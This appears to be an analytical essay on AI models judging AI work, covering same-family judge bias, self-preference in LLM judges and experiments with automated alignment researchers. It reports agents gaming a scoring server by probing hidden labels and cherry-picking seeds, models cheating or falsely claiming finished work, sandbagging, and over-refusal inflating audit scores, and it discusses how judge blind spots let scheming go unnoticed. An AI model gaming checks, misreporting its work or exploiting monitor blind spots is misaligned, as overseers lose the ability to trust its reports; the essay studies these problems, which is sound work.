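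Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation, then compared it with the unaltered model. The two models' scores for this trait differed by about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 was the investigator conducting the conversations, and by around 6 with other investigators. This shows that a fair judge can miss a strong trait if the investigator fails to bring it out. It is not evidence of favoritism, because GPT-5 had no evident reason to favor either version.

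### One family on both sides of the audit

The case against same-family evaluation is that related models may agree because they share assumptions rather than because they are right. Suppose Claude models tend to treat the coding agent's new administrator rights as a reasonable shortcut. A new Claude model takes the shortcut, the Claude judge passes it, and a third Claude model that reviews the assessment finds nothing wrong, all because of the same assumption.

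Agreement can even make the worse pair of judges look better. Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 unsafe actions. If their errors are independent, they both miss about 4 and disagree on about 32. If they share 15 of their errors, they both miss at least 15 and disagree on at most 10. A developer who chose the pair that agreed more often would let almost four times as many unsafe actions through.

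Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models and found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other more than any other pair did. This fits the critics' concern but doesn't prove it, because the two models also came closest to human scores, and accurate judges tend to agree with each other. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure would help because it subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

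The developers reply that they don't rely on agreement alone. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their scores and Opus 4.1's. With so few transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these same Claude models, which probably helped those models more than the others.

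A more basic weakness of rank correlation is that it cannot detect uniform leniency. The correlation would still be 0.86 if the judge lowered every misconduct score by two points. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting scores into low, medium and high bands. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed best in the low and high bands, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error.

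Planted misbehavior is a stronger check because the developer knows what the judge should find. Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten unusual traits, such as flattery or defending the interests of inanimate objects. The evaluation clearly separated the altered models from the ordinary ones for every trait except self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as much as the altered version did, and the evaluation had scored both accordingly. An evaluation built on Claude models can therefore detect at least one fault that ordinary Claude models have. The judge did not share most of the other traits, so they are a poor test for shared blind spots.

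People also read some transcripts, but the judge model's scores often determine which ones. To look for sandbagging in Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts. A researcher then reviewed every transcript, or part of one, that scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging or above 3 for generally concerning behavior. Of these twenty, one contained genuine sandbagging.

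The low cut-offs are a sensible precaution, because a slightly lenient judge will still flag most problems. But a judge with a blind spot for sandbagging would give a sandbagged transcript a 0, so the researcher would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If the researcher found no sandbagging in 100 of them, they could be 95 percent confident that at most about 3 percent of the unflagged transcripts contained any.

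Outside testing and analysis of a model's internals can provide more independent evidence. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes both, and its alignment assessment of Opus 5 includes testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. These checks weaken the argument that a lenient Claude judge could by itself clear an unsafe model. But they don't measure how lenient the judge is, so a developer can't use them to decide how far to trust the judge's scores on the many behaviors that outsiders didn't examine.

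A direct measurement would have judges from different families grade unlabeled misconduct by different models. Let $m_J(S)$ be the share of the successor's known unsafe actions that a judge $J$ from the same family misses. Let $O$ be another developer's model, and let $K$ be a judge unrelated to either model. The family's undeserved leniency is then

$$D=\big(m_J(S)-m_J(O)\big)-\big(m_K(S)-m_K(O)\big).$$

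Suppose the Claude judge misses 12 percent of a new Claude model's unsafe actions and 6 percent of the other model's, while the unrelated judge misses 9 and 8 percent. $D$ is (12 − 6) − (9 − 8) = 5 points. The subtraction removes each judge's general leniency and allows for the possibility that the new model's misconduct is harder for any judge to spot. The list of unsafe actions would have to come from people or observable outcomes, because a list compiled by Claude would omit any that Claude can't detect.

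Such a test would need about 1,000 unsafe actions from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, so collecting 1,000 natural examples would take more than 10 million completions. Researchers could provoke or script the misconduct instead, but scripted actions may lack the successor's own style and reasoning, which the test must preserve.

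## AI judgment of AI-produced safety research

Researchers can measure what a judge misses in an audit by comparing its verdicts with a list of known unsafe actions. Safety research often produces claims that can't be checked against such a list, such as the claim that a training method keeps models honest even when lying would serve them better. Someone has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and developers have begun to ask models to assess it too.

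Who judges the work matters less when a task has a clear answer. If an AI agent writes a faster sorting program, timing the program can correct a biased reviewer's verdict. If the agent writes a paper on honesty, its experiments record how a model answered test questions, but a person or a model still has to judge what those answers imply about behavior elsewhere, and the reviewer's bias can affect that conclusion.

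### What experiments can settle

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) by how people can check it. *Empirical* research, such as testing whether a training method reduces deception, makes predictions that further experiments can confirm or refute. *Conceptual* research includes describing how an AI system might become dangerous, or arguing from many pieces of evidence that a particular system is safe. Experiments and proofs don't help much in checking conceptual research before people have to rely on it, so readers can only think about it and argue. Even a theory as abstract as Einstein's relativity wouldn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions.

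Carlsmith is optimistic about automating empirical alignment research for several reasons. Scientists have a good record of telling sound experimental work from unsound. An automated researcher would only have to match the best human experts, whose work other experts already evaluate. Companies that want AI systems to do biology, or to build better AI, have similar trouble checking the results and will pay to solve the problem. Plentiful empirical research could also make conceptual research easier to check. For instance, automated researchers could run many experiments on whether people reach better verdicts after hearing two models argue opposite sides.

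He is less hopeful about conceptual work because people have a weak record of evaluating it. Disagreements in philosophy or about the long-term future can persist however long people argue.

The distinction is useful, but a single project can include both kinds of work. Even if ten laboratories repeated an honesty test and got the same number, they would still need an argument that the number measures honesty. An AI reviewer is most helpful with such arguments when it points to a specific flaw, which a person can then check. If it reports no flaws, the person has nothing specific to check, and the reviewer may have missed a flaw because it has the same blind spot as the researcher.

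### How research could mislead without sabotage

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a leading proposal for making very powerful AI systems safe. Under the proposal, today's agents help people study the next model and write an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is reassuring enough, the new model joins the research team and helps assess its own successor.

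An agent that was itself scheming could sabotage the research, but Bowkis and colleagues set that danger aside. They argue that the plan could fail even without it:

1. Developers need a safety assessment that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Writing one involves judgments that have no clear criteria and that people get wrong in consistent ways.
3. The research, or the assessment based on it, will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss.
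4. Errors in AI-produced research will be harder to notice than errors in human research.
5. Developers can't safely release the model to find out whether the assessment was wrong.

If all five claims hold, a developer could release a dangerous model in the sincere belief that it is safe.

Researchers can't give a powerful model a real opportunity to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Instead, they use honesty tests or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. One difficult judgment is how much the results reveal about the powerful model.

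Combining results that share an uncertainty also requires difficult judgment. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a harmless model would always pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. All ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every test. Each paper states this uncertainty correctly.

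A scheming model then has a 55 percent chance of passing any one test. If the developers treat the papers as independent, they will calculate its chance of passing all ten as $0.55^{10}$, or about 0.25 percent. The correct figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101,$$

or about 10 percent. After ten passes, the developers would estimate the probability of scheming at 0.06 percent, when it should be about 2.5 percent, roughly forty times higher. No paper contains a mistake, and an eleventh test based on the same theory would hardly change the correct figure.

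Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to notice. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file in a way that reveals a test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents that share weights and training data may produce research with the same weaknesses. Agents can also write more than people have time to read carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too unfamiliar for people to follow.

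In most sciences, later results correct such errors. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. But developers who release a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### Where favoritism enters the argument

Correlated error is one reason AI research may be harder to check, and it makes evidence harder to combine. But papers can also share uncertainties because human reviewers have the same biases or because every project uses the same method. The claims about stand-ins, human approval, unfamiliar mistakes, volume and the lack of safe feedback don't depend on correlated error between models.

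The argument does not depend on favoritism, but favoritism becomes relevant if developers handle the volume of research by having models review it. Bowkis and colleagues consider letting an agent choose a few key papers for people to combine, and observe that people would then have to trust its choice. An agent would choose badly if it overrated reasoning like its own, but also if it had no such preference and missed the same errors. Agents may also come to design the measures of success that other agents optimize for, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that used it. Eliminating self-preference would remove one source of error, but most of the argument would still hold.

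I am least certain of the claim that AI errors are harder to notice than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and, in 29 percent of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. These cases are good evidence that agents misreport their work, but much weaker evidence that the misreporting escapes notice, because the developers caught it. The paper proposes a better test, which would give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Researchers would then know the correct results and could count the errors that reviewers missed.

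Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that experiments need interpretation and that a safety assessment is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build expert-level automated researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make the most important judgments in the early stages of automation, but point out that an agent running a seemingly routine test also makes many small judgments, such as which behavior to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Whether people can keep control of the important judgments depends partly on the combined effect of the small ones.

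### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

Two experiments provide a partial test. Both used *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose, run and interpret experiments on making AI systems safe. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

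The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat answers was the preferred one. The agents tried to increase the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $a$ is the student's accuracy under the new method, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the student could reach 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6 percent, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4 percent.

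Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had some advantages, since they could invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts to the server that calculated the score.

That server compared the student's answers with labels the agents couldn't see. The researcher was a Claude model, and the teacher and student were Qwen models. The score didn't depend on any model's judgment, so favoritism can't explain the result.

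The agents still found ways to game the score. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that wrote them and learned which groups tended to be right. Agents also trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. For the five test questions they were least sure about, they changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden label.

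Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used tricks such as running the code. An external check can remove a judge's bias and still fail if agents can manipulate the check or learn its answers. The 0.97 is also probably somewhat too high, because unlimited submissions let the agents choose methods by their test scores.

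To see how far the methods generalized, the team applied two of them to the other tasks. The best one reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding.

The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the model's score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical account gives its PGR as 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model.

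In the production trial, a high score on small models predicted little about results on a large one. This is a harmless example of the problem with stand-ins, and the team could discover it by running the trial. A developer who wants to know whether a model would cause harm if it had a real opportunity may have no comparable trial to run.

The experiment also produced evidence that copies of one model do similar research. When all nine agents received the same starting instructions, they soon converged on a few ideas and recovered much less of the gap. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction kept the ideas varied. Ten papers by copies of one model are likely to be less independent than ten papers by different people, although similar ideas aren't the same as shared errors. Automated research may be easier to inspect in one respect, because the agents kept records of every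 failed attempt, which human researchers rarely publish.

### Ten failures and a Claude auditor

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment covering ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours retraining a small open model. The five small models came from five other developers. Each attempt had one graphics processor for about 30 minutes, and the rules barred the agents from copying behavior from a stronger model.

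Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the team calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed, then took the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 40, 30 and 20 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 29 percent overall, and one that made no progress on any single benchmark would score zero.

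This rule made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. When a team of agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the distance on that benchmark, but 2.0 and −11.9 percent on two benchmarks the team had not used. When agents worked with several benchmarks per failure, the leading methods for all ten failures also beat the original models on an extra benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

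The team then audited the chosen methods with Petri, an open-source tool that, like Anthropic's release audit, uses an investigator model and a judge. In these main experiments, the team didn't use audit scores to choose methods. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure, but by varying amounts. On a ten-point scale where lower is safer, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner, so further progress on the benchmarks had produced no measurable gain in the audit.

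Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran these audits and judged them, so the grader and the researcher are related models. The table compares the sources of the main verdicts in both experiments.

| Result | Researcher | Model trained | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap (April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | Hidden labels |
| Benchmark scores (August) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Small models from other developers | Fixed rules and language-model judges |
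| Behavioral audit (August) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Small models from other developers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Cheating count (August) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Small models from other developers | Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

Self-preference is unlikely to explain much of the audit result. Any general leniency in Sonnet 4.6's judgments would apply to both the original and retrained models and cancel in the comparison. The answers also had little chance of picking up Claude's style, because the small models trained mostly on their own text, public data and templates.

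A shared idea of good behavior is harder to rule out. If Claude models tended to regard evasive answers as honest, the agents might train a model to be evasive and the Claude judge would approve. The benchmarks offer some protection because other researchers designed most of them, but language models also graded some of the benchmark answers.

The cheating count depends much more on Claude's judgment. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 inspected each method's code before training. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the agents' full records, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever Sonnet 5 had flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, while others had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The monitors found no cheating in any winning method. But the count includes only what Claude models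 recognized as cheating, so it is too low if the agents used shortcuts that both they and the monitors classified as acceptable.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on at least one of the ten failures. These recruits proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving new groups of agents a human proposal as their starting point did not improve results.

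The comparison was uneven, as the authors acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also overstates the winner's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average.

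Favoritism toward Claude's proposals can't explain why the agents won, because the benchmarks scored the retrained models without reference to the proposals. The study's novelty comparison lacks this protection, because Claude models gave the scores. In one variant, agents could train a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated it surprising, and they could resubmit until it did. The winning methods for two failures then scored 64 and 66 out of 100 for novelty, compared with 36 and 41 for the human proposals. The high scores may partly reflect how well the agents satisfied a Claude judge. Human experts who didn't know who wrote each proposal could test whether the difference is real.

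### When the audit becomes the target

The main experiments kept the Petri audit separate from the search for better methods. In further runs, agents tried to improve the audit score directly, across ten safety measures at once. On a GLM model with 32 billion parameters, the highest score was 48, but the highest score that was not disqualified was 22. The model that scored 48 failed a check the team had added to catch excessive refusal of harmless requests. Such refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 disqualifications in that run.

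This supports Carlsmith's optimism, because the team identified and rejected a false improvement. It also supports the concern of Bowkis and colleagues. The check existed because researchers already knew that a model can look safer by refusing more. If nobody had foreseen the false improvement, a person would have had to notice it.

The team's checks on general ability were fairly weak. The winning models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test used to disqualify damaged models could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

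One run was much closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained version scored 65 percent for alignment on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

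In this run, the researcher and the target were both Claude models, and the researcher was trying to raise the audit score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the study's other audits. If it also judged this one, Claude models filled every role. A score near the released model's would then show that Claude can train a model to score well with a Claude judge, which is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from people or an unrelated judge. Using the released model as the benchmark doesn't remove this problem, because it would probably do well by that judge's standards too.

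Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger proposals. Their results support Carlsmith's view of work with a measurable outcome but don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument concerns judging work that has no such outcome.

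### When a person reads only the top two

Research without such a measure needs expert judgment, but experts have little time, so a developer might ask a model to choose what they read. Suppose an AI agent writes ten proposals for testing whether a new model is deceptive. Six wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a test from real use. Only the other four are sound, because they include expensive controls in case it can.

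An AI reviewer from the agent's model family ranks the proposals. A human expert reads the top two in order and approves the first one in which she finds no serious flaw. She never rejects a sound proposal, and she spots the false assumption in a flawed one 80 percent of the time.

If the reviewer identifies the assumption as false, it ranks the sound proposals first and the expert approves one of them. If it shares the agent's blind spot but ranks the proposals on unrelated merits, the top two are both flawed with probability 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three. But the blind spot is likely to affect the ranking, because a reviewer that treats the controls as unnecessary counts their cost against the four sound proposals and ranks those last. The expert then reads two flawed proposals, and the probability that she misses the error in at least one and approves a flawed proposal is 1 − 0.8², or 36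 percent.

| The AI reviewer | Expert approves a sound proposal | Expert approves a flawed one | Expert rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the false assumption | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Misses it and ranks on other merits | 61% | 17% | 21% |
| Misses it and marks down the controls | 0% | 36% | 64% |

In the last case, the expert ends up with no sound proposal even if she makes no mistake. She may conclude that the agent had no good ideas, although four sound proposals remain unread.

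This can happen even if the reviewer doesn't favor the agent. The reviewer would rank a human proposal with the same false assumption just as highly, so hiding the author's name or disguising the style wouldn't help. A reviewer from another model family would help only if it didn't make the same assumption. If people had written some of the proposals, a preference for AI prose could also lower the ranking of those proposals.

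The expert can do better without reading more. If she reads both the top proposal and one drawn at random from the other nine before deciding, she will see a sound proposal four times in nine instead of never. The sound proposal may also help her judge the top-ranked one. It includes controls because a model might recognize a test, and after reading about that possibility, she is more likely to notice that the top-ranked proposal ignores it.

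## Whether the effect grows with capability

A more capable reviewer might notice the false assumption in the six flawed proposals, but it might also be more likely to approve the mistakes it still makes. So the claim that self-favoring grows with capability can mean three different things.

The *frequency claim* is that a more capable judge picks its own answer over a better one in a larger share of all its verdicts. The *strength claim* is that a more capable judge is more likely to pick its own answer when that answer is worse. The *harm claim* is that each of these mistaken verdicts does more damage when the judge is more capable.

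Suppose a weak judge's own answer is worse than a rival's in 40 percent of pairs, and the judge still prefers it in 40 percent of those. The judge then wrongly favors its own answer in 16 percent of all pairs. Suppose a strong judge's answer is worse in only 10 percent of pairs, but the judge prefers it in 60 percent of those. It wrongly favors its own answer in 6 percent of all pairs. The strong judge is more likely to prefer its own answer when that answer is worse, but it makes this mistake less often overall because its answer is worse in fewer pairs.

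If $q$ is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is worse, $E$ is again the judge's error rate in those pairs, and $h$ is the average damage from a bad verdict, then the expected damage per verdict is

$$q \times E \times h.$$

The strong judge does more harm overall only if each of its bad verdicts does more than 16/6 (about 2.7) times as much harm as one of the weak judge's.

The fall in frequency also depends on the rivals. If they improve as fast as the judge, $q$ stays at 40 percent and the strong judge gives bad verdicts in 24 percent of pairs. Testing a new judge against old, weak rivals can therefore make it look safer than it would be when comparing current models.

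### Larger judges on questions with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The judges answered 500 competition math problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of programming problems. Each judge then compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Answer keys and unit tests showed which answers were correct.

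Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 for math, 0.71 for knowledge and 0.90 for code. They also chose their own answers more often. On math, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55 percent of comparisons, and the 3-billion-parameter version did so in 2 percent. (Judges could also declare a tie.)

Most of the large models' self-preference was merited. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97 percent of the time in math, 84 percent in knowledge and 85 percent in code. The smallest Llama judge was right 52 percent of the time in math, 33 percent in knowledge and 53 percent in code when it chose its own.

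A judge with a high merited share is seldom wrong when it prefers its own answer, but it may still be unfair. The strong judge in the example deserves to win 90 percent of its comparisons, so 90 percent of its choices would be merited even if it always chose its own answer without reading either one.

The team tested the strength claim using only pairs where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. The table shows how often the judge still chose its own answer, averaged over the seven rivals.

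| Judge | Math | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |

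The rate generally rose with size for the Qwen judges. For the Llama judges, it generally rose with size on knowledge questions but showed little trend on math and none on code. The larger Gemma judge had a higher rate than the smaller one on math but slightly lower rates on the other two tasks.

Qwen2.5-72B's 86 percent on math overstates the problem, because the average gives every rival equal weight. The rate was 100 percent against five rivals, most of them small models that were probably rarely right when Qwen was wrong. It was 53 percent against GPT-4o and 50 percent against Mistral-Small. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, they got 54 percent overall.

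The trend can reverse depending on the rival model. On knowledge questions against GPT-4o, the rate at which Qwen judges chose their own wrong answers fell from 59 percent for the smallest judge to 21 percent for the largest. Against five of the seven rivals, the rate was higher for the largest judge than for the smallest. This may be because a very small rival sometimes picks the right option by luck and gives a poor reason for it. A good judge might then prefer a well-argued wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

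### Fewer mistakes, but harder ones to catch

A stronger judge can also appear more biased even if it treats each kind of mistake the same way a weaker judge does. For example, a weak judge might give wrong answers in 40 of 100 pairs, of which 24 are slips, such as a misread number, and 16 are misconceptions. If it approves 20 percent of its slips and 70 percent of its misconceptions, it approves 16 of its 40 wrong answers, or 40 percent. A strong judge that makes 2 slips and 8 misconceptions, and approves them at the same two rates, approves 6 of its 10 wrong answers, or 60 percent, because misconceptions make up a larger share of its mistakes.

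These are the totals from the original example. The rate rose from 40 to 60 percent only because the strong judge avoided most of the slips, which were the easier mistakes to catch.

Roytburg and colleagues' stand-in test partly controls for this by comparing wrong answers to the same question. The next table applies their published rates for knowledge questions to the number of wrong answers they tested. The last column shows the number of wrong picks beyond what the stand-in rate predicts.

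| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Picks own | Picks stand-in | Wrong picks | Beyond stand-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 93 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 31 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | 39 | −26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 38 | 14 |

The larger Qwen judge made a third as many wrong picks as the smaller one, but about twice as many that the test links to its own authorship. So for Qwen, the frequency claim is false if it covers all wrong picks, but may be true if it covers only those caused by self-preference. The counts are too small to be sure, and a stand-in with a different wrong answer doesn't fully control for misconceptions. But when Roytburg and colleagues kept only stand-ins with the same wrong answer, the three judges that still favored themselves were all large.

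The same test supports the strength claim on general requests. The excess there was about zero for the Qwen judges with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and 5, 9 and 12 points for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. On math, however, all four Llama judges picked the stand-ins slightly more often than their own wrong answers. Size also can't be the only cause, because Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same number of parameters but had excesses of 7 and 23 points on knowledge questions.

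Mahbub and Feng found a similar pattern in their reading-comprehension experiment. DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger judges, chose its own answers in 73 percent of comparisons, though they deserved to win only 66 percent. Random errors can't explain this, because they would have pulled the figure down toward 50 percent. The weaker judges chose their own answers less often than those answers deserved. DeepSeek-V3 was also a more accurate judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate when its own answer was wrong.

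### What longer reasoning changes

Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether judges do better if they reason before giving a verdict. They compared immediate verdicts with verdicts given after a short written explanation, usually 100 to 500 tokens. For long reasoning, they used versions of the same Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. These judges typically wrote 400 to 1,500 tokens.

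Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer less often with reasoning, but the size of the drop varied by task. On code, the rate was 50 percent without reasoning, 30 percent with a short explanation and 5 percent in the long-reasoning version. On math, the figures were 71, 56 and 35 percent. On knowledge questions, they were 76, 57 and 56 percent, so long reasoning added almost nothing to a short explanation. This makes sense if reasoning helps a judge find a faulty step but can't supply a fact the judge never learned.

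The long-reasoning judges were separately trained models that judged their own new answers, so reasoning time was not the only difference. Roytburg and colleagues also found that short explanations had inconsistent effects after the stand-in correction, and that self-preference tended to rise in the Qwen judges.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that with reasoning, a judge picks its own wrong answers 40 percent of the time instead of 60, and picks the stand-ins 20 percent of the time instead of 50. The judge now makes fewer mistakes on both, but its excess preference for its own answers has doubled from 10 to 20 percentage points.

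### Comparisons across developers

The pattern is much less clear across model families than within them. In an experiment that Żatuchin summarizes, 20 models judged their own answers against other models' answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own answers and nine favored the other models'. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to tell good answers from bad ones reliably predicted its bias. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 were equally good at telling good answers from bad ones, but one was almost neutral and the other chose its own answers 23 points more often than a fair judge would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 23 points less often than a fair judge would.

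The result depends on GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of which answers were equal in quality. It also can't test the strength claim directly, because neither answer in a pair was worse. A judge's bias can also differ between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own answers here, but in Pombal and colleagues' experiment it was much too lenient toward its own faulty code.

Żatuchin also cites an experiment by Guey and Bougault, in which a program decided which answers were valid. They found no self-preference in four families of mid-tier models, but could have missed effects of up to 13 points. That is more than twice the average excess in Roytburg and colleagues' data.

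*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) covers judges that process images as well as text. All of them favored themselves, but the strength of the bias did not track capability. It was relatively strong in both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Gemma 3 4B, and relatively weak in GPT-4o.

The medical experiment in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used the most recent models. Eight judges ranked eight unlabeled answers to each of 620 questions from practicing doctors. The table shows how many places higher each judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did on average.

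| Family | Higher-tier model | Bias | Mid-tier model | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 |

The higher-tier model was more biased in three of the four families. In a second test, where the models interviewed simulated patients, it was more biased in all four, although the gap was only 0.05 places for OpenAI and 0.01 for Google. The two models in the Google pair, and in the Qwen pair, also come from different generations, so they differ in more than capability.

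The paper concludes that self-preference does not follow answer quality, partly because Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers but had only the fourth-largest bias. However, a judge can't rank its own answer higher than first, so a judge with better answers has less room to favor them. Opus 5 ranked its answer above 99.4 percent of competing answers, for an average place of 1.04, while the other judges placed it at about 2.0. Its bias, the difference between the two, was 0.97 and could hardly have been larger than 1.0. The other judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers an average place of about 4.7, so its bias could have reached 3.7.

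The ranking therefore can't show whether Opus 5 favors itself less than Sol does, or whether it was wrong to put its own answers first. If those answers were the best, the other judges ranked them too low, perhaps because each favored its own. A blind review by doctors could settle this, but it is incomplete.

### Arguments for growth

Stronger judges could favor their own text more reliably if they are better at recognizing it (*self-recognition*). In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, replacing two words reduced self-recognition most in the stronger judges, which suggests that they rely more on their own wording. But it is unclear whether recognition causes the preference, and Żatuchin cites work that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

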